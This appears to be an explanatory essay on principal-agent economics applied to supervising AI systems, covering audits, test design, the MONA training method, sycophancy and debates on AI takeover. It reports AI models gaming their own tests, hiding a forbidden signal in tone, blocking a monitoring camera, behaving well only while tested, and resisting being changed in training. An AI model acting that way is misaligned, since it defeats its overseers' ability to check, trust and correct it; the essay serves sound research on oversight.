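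The defender suggested showing the agent invented examples of plagiarism and their penalties. The commenter objected that the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of plagiarism in the examples, while the principal most needs protection from tricks that nobody has thought of. But the commenter agreed that the scheme might work if the agent had reliable estimates of its average reward. One way to provide these estimates is to train a reward model on the audit results and subtract its predicted penalty from every score. This replaces one enormous penalty with many small ones, but it lets the agent exploit the reward model's prediction errors.

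The Hugging Face attack that METR investigated is some evidence for the defender's side, because the agents responded to a check that apparently didn't exist. But they looked for a way around it, so a capable planner that expects a penalty may still not do honest work.

### When the auditor has incentives too

The calculation so far assumes a fixed audit rate. If the auditor is also a trained system, its behaviour depends on its own rewards, and it has little to gain from checking an agent that nearly always does good work.

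Agarwal and colleagues model a solver, which produces an answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to challenge it. The solver gains Ω from bad work, for instance because its earlier training rewarded plausible guesses. It also receives a reward that is D lower when an audit finds a fault than when an audit approves the work or nobody checks it. The auditor earns c for catching a fault, loses w for a false alarm, and pays k for each audit. When both sometimes behave well and sometimes badly, neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone if

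share of good work = (c − k) / (c + w) and share of work audited = Ω / D.

Suppose c = 1, w = 0.2, k = 0.1, Ω = 0.2 and D = 1. The solver does good work 75 per cent of the time, and the auditor checks 20 per cent of the solver's work. If the principal quadruples the solver's penalty by setting D to 4, the auditor checks only 5 per cent, but the share of good work stays at 75 per cent. To increase that share, the principal has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, setting c to 5 raises it to 94 per cent.

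Trained systems adjust gradually and may never settle at this balance. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either let the program pass or wrote one test meant to expose a bug. After each round, a controller measured the results on separate problems and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round, favouring those that had worked well.

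With this adaptive scheme, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent. The share ended between 59.8 and 62.2 per cent with each of two fixed reward schemes and with a solver trained without an auditor.

Part of the improvement came from answering less often. On LiveCodeBench, a different set of programming problems, the adaptive solver submitted wrong programs for 57 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for a solver trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. But it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems overall. It did worse than even the untrained model on the principal's own scale of values. Agarwal and colleagues suggest readjusting that scale for new kinds of problems. They ran each scheme only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

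The experiment also avoided the central difficulty of cognitive delegation, because the controller chose the rewards using real tests of whether programs were correct. A principal who can't measure true value on at least a sample of the work has no comparable results to guide the controller.

### Tests that look like the real task

An agent that can tell which tasks the principal will check can behave well on those and badly on the rest. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what a principal could achieve if the agent could not tell these tasks apart.

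In their model, a principal tests an agent and then decides whether to deploy it on the real task. The agent may share the principal's goals or have conflicting ones. On each occasion it can act well or badly. An agent with conflicting goals gains R by acting badly in the real task and loses 1 by acting well. It gets nothing if the principal doesn't deploy it. If it can recognise a test, it acts well in every test and badly once deployed, so the tests are worthless.

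Now suppose that the principal makes the tests look exactly like the real task and erases the agent's memory after each one. The agent can't plan to behave now and misbehave later, because every occasion looks the same to it. It can only choose a probability p of acting well and use it every time. If the principal deploys only agents that pass all N tests, the agent's expected gain is

pᴺ × [(1 − p) × R − p],

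which is highest when p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 9, an agent with conflicting goals passes a single test 45 per cent of the time, ten tests in a row 13 per cent of the time, and 100 in a row about once in 100,000 attempts. It would never act well more than 90 per cent of the time, because it would then do better by not being available for the real task. A long enough series of tests will therefore almost certainly expose it.

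A principal that can tolerate occasional bad actions may prefer to deploy such an agent and restrain it. For example, it could deploy any agent that acts well in at least 89 per cent of a very long series of tests. With R = 9, the agent would act well slightly more often than that in the tests, and equally often in the real task because it can't tell the two apart. The principal must commit to this rule in advance. Otherwise, once the principal expected the agent to be worth deploying, it would deploy the agent whatever the tests showed, and the agent would have no reason to act well.

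The principal could also create this uncertainty without erasing the agent's memory, by choosing the number of tests at random. Chen and colleagues show that this can in theory work as well as erasing memory, but only if the principal commits to deploying the agent even at moments when an agent with conflicting goals would certainly act badly. Without that commitment, the principal learns nothing from the tests.

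Tests can expose bad agents even if the agents notice clues about whether they are being tested, as long as every clue they could see in the real task also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. The scheme fails if some clue appears only in real use, because an agent can then behave well until it sees that clue, as in the earlier example of an agent that waits for someone to factor RSA-2048.

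The model assumes that the agent knows, or can infer, how many tests there are and how the principal will use them. An agent shaped by reinforcement learning may not make this calculation, for the reason the commenter raised against Saunders. The model also assumes that the principal can recognise good and bad actions in the tests, which Chen and colleagues call a potentially critical assumption. For cognitive work, the principal therefore needs test tasks that it knows the answers to, and these must look like tasks that it doesn't know the answers to. For example, it could test for plagiarism by limiting the agent to a library of 50 books that the principal has read, but an agent used to a million books might notice the change.

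### Judging results, steps or proposals

The principal can also choose which stage of the work to score. Final results are attractive because the agent can't argue with them, but an agent rewarded for recorded results can gain by tampering with the record.

In 2014, Christiano proposed a different arrangement, the approval-directed agent. The agent estimates how highly the principal would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The principal rates the proposed action without waiting for its consequences. The agent does only what looks good to both itself and the principal, so the weaker of their two judgements limits its decisions. In chess, it would pass over a winning move if the principal thought the move was bad.

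The ratings must reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and that the principal knows whether it will. If the principal rates the best option 1 and every other option 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so the agent crosses. If the principal instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it wastes only a little time, the detour has the higher expected rating.

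Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits a step only with

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the principal's estimate of how much the step will help later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the principal can see why each step is useful.

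Suppose an agent writes tests for its own program, and thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so trivial tests win by 1.9 to 1.4. MONA counts only the 0.9 for the tests, so the program's later reward gives the agent no reason to write trivial ones. Under MONA, an approval bonus of just 0.1 for thoroughness would lead the agent to write thorough tests. In ordinary training, the bonus would have to exceed 0.5.

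Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then a program, and the program's reward came from the model's own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too simple. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loan applications.** The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality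 did not affect its decisions.
- **Blocking a camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was meant to end the task after one box. Agents trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The agent trained with MONA did not.

In the first two settings, both methods used the same rewards for each step, so scoring the steps separately was not enough to prevent the cheating. It also mattered that later rewards did not influence how the agent learned to take earlier steps.

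The approval must also come from a prediction rather than from what happens next. In a variation of the loan experiment, a second, unchanging copy of the model made the decision, and the researchers used that decision as approval for the rewritten application. The agent learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. A principal who asks better-informed forecasters to predict the reward could have the same problem, because the forecasters might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

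MONA gives up strategies whose value the principal can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. A principal who shared their first impression would have discouraged it. In the grid world, the agent also couldn't complete the task when approval contained a lot of random error, unless it could plan a little further ahead. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating.

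The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. An agent can still flatter the principal in one answer, or write a program that just repeats the expected outputs of its tests. Copying a whole story is also a single step, so MONA would not help with the plagiarism problem. The principal has to divide the work into steps that are small enough to judge and that cannot do serious harm on their own.

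In a 2005 economics paper, *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Andrea Prat showed that a principal can do worse by observing an expert's actions than by observing only their consequences. The experts in his model want to appear able, so when the principal can see their actions, they may ignore their own information and do what an able expert would be expected to do.

In a simplified example, a client asks a consultant whether to launch a product, and waiting is the right choice 70 per cent of the time. Half of all consultants are always right, the others are right 60 per cent of the time, and no consultant knows which kind they are. If consultants report their evidence honestly, 56 per cent of those who recommend waiting are the better kind, compared with 39 per cent of those who recommend launching. A consultant whose evidence favours launching has a 63 per cent chance of being right, but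 will look more able by recommending waiting. If the client sees only whether the advice was right, the consultant does best by following the evidence.

Prat found that the harm can remain even when the principal sees both the action and its consequences. His result applies most directly when the evaluation measures how competent the agent seems. MONA addresses the opposite danger, that the agent will manipulate the consequences the principal sees. Results are better to judge when they arrive soon and are hard to fake, but proposals are safer to judge when the agent could interfere with the results.

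| Scheme | Suitable tasks | Cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare audits with large penalties | A thorough check finds faults and rarely condemns good work | Expensive checks, harsh treatment of honest mistakes, and many training examples if detection is rare | The agent avoids valuable but risky tasks, or audits keep finding the same faults |
| An auditor whose rewards change during training | The principal can measure true value on a sample | A second system to train and repeated measurement | The auditor stops checking while faults continue, or the solver declines too many tasks |
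| Tests that look like real tasks | The principal can imitate the real task and knows the test answers | Building realistic tests and controlling what the agent remembers | Later checks find more faults in real work than in tests |
| Judging final results | Results arrive soon and are hard to fake | Waiting for results and protecting the record | Recorded results improve while an independent measure does not |
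| Judging proposed actions | Long tasks with steps the principal can assess in advance | Good strategies that the principal does not recognise | Approval rises without better results, or the agent gives only conventional advice |

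## Classic principal-agent models and how far they carry over

The large economic literature on delegation includes Becker's model of crime and Prat's model of transparency. The models closest to the cognitive problem deal with hidden effort, jobs in which the principal can measure only part of the work, and pay that depends on a boss's opinion. They explain why rewarding a measure can backfire and when weaker incentives do better. But nearly all of them assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which is doubtful when the agent is a capable AI system.

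### Hidden effort

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of an employer who hires a miner but can't see how hard he works. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. The mine brings in $2,000 if he finds gold and $500 if he doesn't. On a fixed wage, which the example sets at zero, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the employer expects $1,000. A bonus of $100 for finding gold is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

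Suppose the miner cares only about his average pay and the effort he makes. Working hard adds $33 to his average pay, which is just enough to compensate him for the effort. But he receives $67 on average, because he would sometimes have found gold without trying. The other $33 is an agency rent, pay beyond what he needed to accept the job, which he gets because the employer can't see his effort. The rent would disappear if the employer could pay him $67 for a find and fine him $33 for finding nothing. He would still be $100 better off finding gold than finding nothing, but his average pay would only compensate him for his effort.

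Bengt Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out the best pay rule for an agent who dislikes risk. The agent chooses an effort e, which costs him c(e). Effort and luck together produce a result x, and the principal pays s(x). In the simplest version, the principal chooses the pay rule and the effort it wants in order to

maximise E[x − s(x)],

subject to two conditions. The agent's expected satisfaction from his pay, E[u(s(x))], minus c(e), must be at least what he could get elsewhere. And no other effort may suit him better under that pay rule.

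If effort is either high or low, the best rule satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = k + m × [1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)],

where k and m are positive constants, u′ is the agent's satisfaction from a little more pay, and f_H(x) and f_L(x) are the probabilities of the result x after high and low effort. When x is more likely after high effort, the bracket is positive and the agent earns more. For the miner, the bracket is +0.5 after a find and −1 after a failure.

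Pay depends on what the result reveals about effort, and only indirectly on how good the result is. If a very high result is more typical of low effort than of high effort, the best rule is to pay less for it. A principal who knows that suspiciously perfect work usually comes from cheating could pay less for such work for the same reason.

The agent earns no rent in this model, because the principal lowers his pay until he is barely willing to accept. The principal still loses something, since it has to compensate him for the risk that good work will turn out badly.

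In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) pointed out that the rule punishes bad results as if they were evidence of laziness, even though the principal already knows that the agent is working hard, because it designed the contract to make him do so. The principal can't see the agent's effort but can forecast it, since it knows his options, his preferences, and how each level of effort affects the result.

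The 1979 paper also shows that an extra signal, however noisy, improves the contract exactly when it provides information about the agent's action that the result does not. This is the **informativeness principle**. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. If a householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss provides no further information about the precautions.

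This supports several of the remedies described earlier, including imperfect audits. But the principle assumes a fixed relation between action and signal, and rewarding a signal can change that relation, as it did with the chain of thought. The designer therefore has to consider how informative a signal will be after the agent has adapted to it.

### Several tasks, only some of them measured

Holmström met a version of the problem before he became an economist. At 23, he worked for Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate, collecting data from its factories for a computer model that top management would use to decide on investments. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers to give him so that its results would favour their plans. He came to doubt the data and recommended that the company give up the project.

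In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure well. A software company can easily record when a programmer finishes, but not how good the program is. If it pays more for speed, the programmer takes time away from quality. The best contract may therefore have to weaken the reward for a measure even though it is informative, according to *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod and Tan, 2016). Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms are often harmful, and that some jobs should have no performance pay. He cited the bank Wells Fargo, where strong incentives led some managers to sell fake accounts.

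The same reasoning limits the informativeness principle. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes the puzzle of why many companies do not compare their chief executive's results with their industry's, even though a rise in oil prices makes almost every oil company profitable. Removing the effect of oil prices would give a better measure of the executive's effort. But Holmström warned that removing it completely would distort investment, because an executive should consider oil prices when deciding where to drill.

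The following illustration, with made-up numbers, shows how strong an incentive should be. An agent can put in useful effort, a, and gaming, g, which together cost it (a² + g²)/2. Gaming raises the score by half as much as useful effort does, and it harms the principal:

- score = a + 0.5g
- value to the principal = a − g
- pay = b × score

The agent increases each activity until a little more of it would cost as much as it earns, so a = b and g = 0.5b. The total surplus is the principal's value minus the agent's costs. Pay cancels out, since one side loses what the other gains. The surplus is therefore

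0.5b − 0.625b².

| Pay per point, b | Useful effort | Gaming | Score | Value | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

The best choice is b = 0.4, which gives a surplus of 0.1. Raising b to 1 makes the score two and a half times as high, but the principal and agent together would then be better off if the agent did nothing. If gaming were impossible, b = 1 would be best and would give a surplus of 0.5. Weak pay therefore limits the damage from gaming, but it achieves only a fifth of the surplus possible with a measure that can't be gamed.

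George Baker also argued in 1992 that a measure is good for setting pay when the agent's actions affect it in the same way as they affect value, and that correlation between the two is not enough. If luck adds the same large random amount to both the score and the value in the illustration, they will be almost perfectly correlated, but the best b will still be 0.4, because luck doesn't change how much the agent gains by gaming. Reward models can have the same problem, as Meta's accurate prediction of hearts showed.

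### When the measure is a boss's opinion

Canice Prendergast's 1993 model of "yes men" is close to the cognitive problem because the manager can check the work only against her own opinion. Suppose she has a rough estimate of next year's sales and asks an analyst for another. She can't wait a year to find out who is right, so she pays him more the closer his figure comes to hers. This gives him a reason to do the research, since both figures estimate the same sales, but also a reason to guess what she thinks.

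Suppose their evidence is equally good and the average squared error of her own estimate is 1. If the analyst has no idea what she thinks, he does best by reporting his evidence. She averages the two figures, and her error falls to 0.5. Now suppose he has an impression of her view, and it predicts her view as well as his evidence does. He then averages the two, so if his evidence points to sales of 140 and his impression is that she expects 100, he reports 120. Even if she allows for this, her error is 0.75. If he knows exactly what she thinks, he repeats it, and her error stays at 1.

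In Prendergast's model, the manager has to trade honesty against effort. She could get an honest report by paying the analyst a fixed wage, but the analyst would have no financial reason to do the research. The analyst can become a yes man without being vain or cowardly, even if the manager reasons perfectly well. Sycophancy in language models may arise in the same way, because a model trained on people's opinions is rewarded for predicting those opinions. One precaution that follows from the example is to keep the principal's view out of the prompt.

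In Milgrom's 1988 model, employees spend working time trying to influence decisions about their pay and position. A firm can reduce this lobbying by giving bosses less discretion or making them harder to reach, but it then loses some of what the employees know. The word limit on critics in debate training involved a similar trade-off.

MacLeod and Tan extend this work to agents who know more about their performance than the principal does, such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers. In their model, one task is productive and the others only make the principal think the agent has done something useful. For example, a mechanic may "repair" a car that had nothing wrong with it and convince the owner that the repair prevented an accident. They also describe how Lincoln Electric paid typists by the keystroke until it found one pressing the same key over and over during her lunch break.

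Under an authority contract, the principal gives an opinion of the work first, and the agent's pay depends only on that opinion. The agent's own information serves to keep the principal honest, since a principal who owes a bonus for good work can save money by calling it bad. Under a sales contract, the agent reports first, for instance by naming a price, and the principal retaliates if the price doesn't match what he saw.

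The sales contract makes more use of the expert's knowledge, but it also lets the expert plan to do different work and then misreport it. Rules that make honesty the expert's best choice after the agreed work may not do so after different work. MacLeod and Tan call this combined plan guile, and show that it can make the sales contract worse even though the better-informed side sets the terms. A designer who asks an agent to report on its own work, as OpenAI did with confessions, should likewise test whether the agent gets more reward by cheating and concealing it than by working honestly and reporting it, because a test of honesty after good work would miss this.

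### What changes when the agent is a trained system

Holmström's problem is hard because the agent dislikes both risk and effort. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so it has no built-in risk aversion. A trained system may also have no aversion to effort unless the developer adds one, for example by penalising long answers. In a footnote to the 1979 paper, Holmström notes that the agent's aversion to effort is essential. If the agent doesn't mind effort up to some limit, it will work to that limit under a contract designed only to share risk optimally.

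When the agent is indifferent to risk, the principal can also solve the problem by letting it keep everything it produces in return for a fixed fee. The agent then has every reason to produce as much as it should. The equivalent in training is to use the true value U as the reward, but a principal who could do that would have no cognitive principal-agent problem. The classic trade-off between effort and risk therefore mostly disappears for a trained agent, but the difficulty of measuring its work remains.

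**The size of the reward.** For an agent with no cost of effort, doubling every reward does not change which output is best. Suppose the agent in the illustration has a fixed capacity instead of a cost, so that a² + g² can be at most 1. It then chooses a = 0.89 and g = 0.45 for any positive b, and the value is 0.45. Lowering b from 1 to 0.4, which raised the surplus before, now has no effect. Making gaming less rewarding does help. If gaming adds only 0.1 to the score instead of 0.5, the agent does much less of it, and the value rises to 0.90.

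Weak incentives have a counterpart in the KL penalty described earlier, because multiplying the reward by b has the same effect as dividing the penalty's strength by b. A fixed wage works partly because people will do some work without extra pay. A developer can similarly fall back on the behaviour the model had before this stage of training.

**Wages and refusal.** An employee can turn down a bad contract, so an employer has to offer enough to make the job worth taking. A model in training can't refuse, so its developer can use fines that would drive the miner away, and the model need not earn the rent that he did. Giving reward also costs the developer no money, which removes the temptation to call good work bad. An AI system that acts over long periods might still gain something like a rent, in the form of resources it can use for its own purposes, such as computing power.

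**Aims.** Economists usually take the agent's preferences as fixed and look for the rules that work best given those preferences. Training changes the preferences themselves, or whatever serves as preferences in a trained system. This gives a developer more power than an employer has, but it also creates a problem that bonus schemes for human workers don't have to deal with. An agent that knows it is in training may want to avoid being changed and choose its behaviour accordingly, as UK AISI's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out.

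Someone who uses a finished model is closer to an ordinary employer, because training has already shaped the model's behaviour. Phelps and Ranson argued in 2023 that this makes the economic framework more relevant, since many people use systems they did not design. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode the interests of the person they were acting for. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in which party had which information, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training.

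### Do smarter agents make delegation worse?

The economist Robin Hanson used the agency literature to challenge a scenario of Christiano's in which AI systems become very good at pursuing easily measured goals, and the measures gradually diverge from what people want. Companies profit by manipulating customers, and advisers persuade investors that their money has done good when it hasn't. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake and game whatever standard people apply to them, and humans eventually lose control.

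Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this amounts to an enormous increase in agency problems, and that he knew of nothing in the literature to support it. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, when agents are hard to replace, and when they can coordinate easily, but have not found that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in a sense infinitely smart, yet the resulting rents and failures are typically modest.

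His example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs agents to manage the kingdom. He suspected that the child would be better off with more capable agents to choose from. He found it plausible that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent produces 100 and the child loses 20 of it, an agent twice as capable might produce 200 and the child would lose 40, keeping 160 instead of 80. For the child to end up worse off, the share lost would have to rise from 20 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

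Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the literature supports Hanson's conclusion. They asked Christiano, who did not think his scenario required unusually large rents. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, save them, and later use them to gain control. Agency models measure how much an agent gains from a job, but not what the agent does with them afterwards. For example, if a bodyguard buys a gun with his wages and later shoots his employer, the models do not count that harm as an agency rent.

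Carlier and Davidson also considered the older worry that an AI system will do something catastrophic that its designers never thought of. Most principal-agent models can't represent such an event, because the principal in them knows every action available to the agent. Carlier and Davidson talked to several specialists in contract theory but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's. Economists who limit one party's reasoning usually limit the agent's, because they often study consumers dealing with sophisticated firms.

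Suppose the agent in the earlier illustration discovers a second kind of gaming, h, which the principal has never imagined. It costs the agent h²/2, adds 2h to the score and reduces value by h. The principal has set b at 0.4, the best choice given the options it knows about. The agent chooses h = 0.8, and the total surplus falls from 0.1 to −1.02. A principal who had known about h would have set b at zero.

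Carlier and Davidson doubted that building such models would teach us much, and the illustration partly supports them. The disaster follows directly from the assumption that h exists and gives the agent a high payoff. We can't use the model to work out whether capable systems will find options like h, which is the question that matters. They were more hopeful about using new models to estimate ordinary rents. These might grow as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, or shrink because developers can copy AI systems easily and make them compete.

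Hanson was not persuaded, and said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think this case is radically different. He argued that critics can complain about unproven assumptions in any theory. Real employers are also unaware of much that their employees could do, he said, so economists would have good reason to include this in their models if leaving it out made them miss a large share of real agency problems. He added that a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as they do in supply and demand.

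He had also said that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that these models do not show huge rents. When a reader asked for examples, he suggested three papers. The reader replied that in all three, either the agent was the limited one or both sides were equally limited.

Hanson is right that the literature gives no reason to expect disaster merely because an agent is clever. But modest losses in models where the principal knows every option are weak evidence about a principal who doesn't know them all. His better evidence is that people often gain by hiring experts who know far more than they do. However, courts, competitors and concern for their professional reputations constrain those experts, and they seldom know of options that nobody else in their field could recognise.

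*Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021) uses computer simulations to vary the intelligence of the principal and the agent in a repeated version of Holmström's model. Neither side knows the average effect of luck, so each estimates it from a memory of one, three, five or all past periods. The four memory lengths for each side and three levels of environmental turbulence gave 48 scenarios, and the researchers ran each 700 times for 20 periods.

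The principal did almost as well as in Holmström's ideal solution in every scenario. The agent did about 20 to 60 per cent worse than in that solution, because the principal offered a smaller share of the output. Giving the principal a better memory increased the agent's share, but giving the agent a better memory had no significant effect.

A more intelligent agent did the principal no harm in these simulations, but this gives Hanson little support, because intelligence here means only remembering more past periods. The agent chooses how hard to work and can't invent new actions. Both sides observe the real output, so the agent has no score to game. The simulations show that the basic model still works when memory is poor, but they don't test the disputed case.

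### Contracts with gaps

Economists also treat the things a principal fails to foresee using the idea of an incomplete contract, which does not specify what should happen in every situation. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, because the parties can't list everything that might happen or prove it in court. *Incomplete contracting and AI alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to AI by treating a reward function as a contract with gaps.

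If a warehouse pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, the contract need not mention the vase in his way. He knows he should walk around it, and if he knocks it over, custom and the courts will supply the missing term. A robot that learns only from the reward for carrying boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. On this view, the agent must also learn the unwritten expectations that people bring to a contract, because a longer list of rewards can't solve the problem alone.

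For cognitive work, many of those unstated expectations concern honesty. A client who asks for a recommendation doesn't add that the studies it cites must exist. A trained agent may know that this is expected and still lack a reason to act on it. In the theory, it also matters who decides what the contract doesn't cover. A developer who can revise the reward, discard a result or refuse to release a model has some protection against gaps that nobody foresaw.

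**Robust contracts.** In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll studied a principal that knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the best guarantee against the rest. He concluded that it should pay the agent a fixed share of the output.

For example, suppose an adviser can carry out a known project that yields 100 on average and costs him 25 in effort. With a share s, he gains 100s − 25 from it. He will choose some unknown alternative only if it gives him at least as much, and since effort can't cost less than nothing, that alternative must yield at least 100 − 25/s. The principal therefore keeps at least

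(1 − s) × (100 − 25/s).

This guarantee reaches its maximum of 25 when s is one half. If the principal were sure there were no other options, a share of one quarter would be just enough to make the project worthwhile for the adviser, and would leave the principal with 75. But with unknown options, that share guarantees the principal nothing.

UK AISI points out that Carroll's result assumes the agent cannot do severe harm, such as sabotage. Suppose a free alternative yields 120 half the time and −1,000 the other half, and the adviser gets half of any gain but bears none of the losses. He chooses the alternative because he expects 30 from it and only 25 from the known project, but the principal loses 470 on average. UK AISI would like economists to find the best contract when such actions are possible, taking into account that reducing the chance of harm can make the agent less useful.

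Sharing output also works only if the principal can measure output. If the agent instead receives a share of a score, the guarantee applies only to the score, and it still holds when the agent takes an unknown action that raises the score without improving the work.

### Deciding whether to delegate at all

A principal who can't remove an agent's conflicting aims may still gain by using the agent. People pay financial advisers more than they would like because the advice is worth it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the choice of whether to use such an agent in terms of three quantities: how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

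Their condition for delegating every possible decision is severe. If the agent shares the principal's values, the principal must "totally trust" it, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must also expect X to be at least t. If the agent's values may differ, the principal must be able to learn everything about its beliefs and values and then come to share its preferences between any two actions. This resembles Christiano's requirement for a well-informed principal, except that here the principal must defer to the agent.

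Delegating a particular kind of decision can require much less. In one of their examples, Alice has to decide whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. On her own she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows one of the amounts that is not in the box. But half the time he acts as if every amount were 4 higher, and the other half as if every amount were 3 lower. His choices would earn Alice 1.92 on average, so his knowledge doesn't quite make up for his bias.

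In another example, Bob shares Alice's values and beliefs but has access to more boxes. Alice earns 0.67 on average if she chooses sensibly among her own three boxes, and 1.9 if Bob chooses for her among his five. Even if Bob took a fee of 1 each time, she would keep 0.9, which is still more than 0.67, so she should delegate. Herrmann and colleagues add that access to more options can also make things much worse, because some of the options available to a capable agent may be terrible.

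A third example is less convincing. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob is cautious, knows one amount that is not in the box, and charges $50 if he opens it. The paper's scoring rule favours hiring him, partly because it counts every loss he avoids as a gain, even though Alice would have avoided those losses anyway. In the 12 equally likely cases, Bob opens the box six times, earning $275 in total and charging $300. Alice would lose about $2 per case on average, and would benefit only if the fee were below about $46.

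The framework is useful for deciding whether to use a finished system for a particular job. It is less useful for designing a reward, because in it the principal is uncertain about the agent's values but does not change them. Training against a flawed evaluation can make the agent both more capable and less well aligned, so a calculation that favours delegation may not hold after the next round of training. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise.

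### Economic models of groups of AI agents

Rauba and colleagues want researchers to treat systems of several AI agents as principal-agent problems. In such a system, one language model often divides a task among others and combines their answers. It doesn't see everything they have read or done, and reading all of it would use up its limited memory and defeat the purpose of delegating. If the other agents also have conflicting aims, the system meets both conditions for an agency problem.

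Two kinds of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, can be described in standard economic terms. A system that is already secretly acting against the principal is a case of moral hazard. One that behaves well to gain trust and deployment, but means to misbehave later, is a case of adverse selection, in which the agent hides its type before the principal hires it, much as a seller might hide that a used car is defective. The distinction is useful because better monitoring helps against moral hazard, while adverse selection calls for tests that a badly intentioned agent would find hard to pass.

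It is less clear whether economic remedies will work. Rauba and colleagues concede that a contract is ill-defined for AI agents, and suggest treating a model's release to the public as the moment of hiring. They answer the objection that language models may not behave like rational economic actors by noting that developers train them to optimise objectives. But an agent can come to exploit a judge without planning to, as described earlier, and a promised bonus would not affect an agent that does not care about it.

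UK AISI's agenda includes another branch of economics, information design, which studies what an informed party chooses to reveal. In one of its standard models, by Kamenica and Gentzkow, an agent can profit without lying. Suppose 30 per cent of an agent's work is good, and the principal approves anything that is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. If the principal could recognise good work, it would approve 30 per cent. Suppose instead that the agent chooses a test that all the good work and three sevenths of the bad work pass. The agent reports every result truthfully, and the principal knows exactly how the test works. Then 60 per cent of the work passes, and half of that is good, so the principal approves everything that passes.

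The principal in this example reasons correctly, but the agent still doubles its approvals by choosing the evidence. The principal would do better to choose the tests itself, which is a reason not to let an agent write the tests for its own program.

According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris lead a project that applies mechanism and information design to AI. The project will model how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and the trade-offs this creates. It will also study memory design, because developers can make an AI system forget, as they would in the proposal for tests that look like the real task. The announcement describes the project's aims but reports no results.
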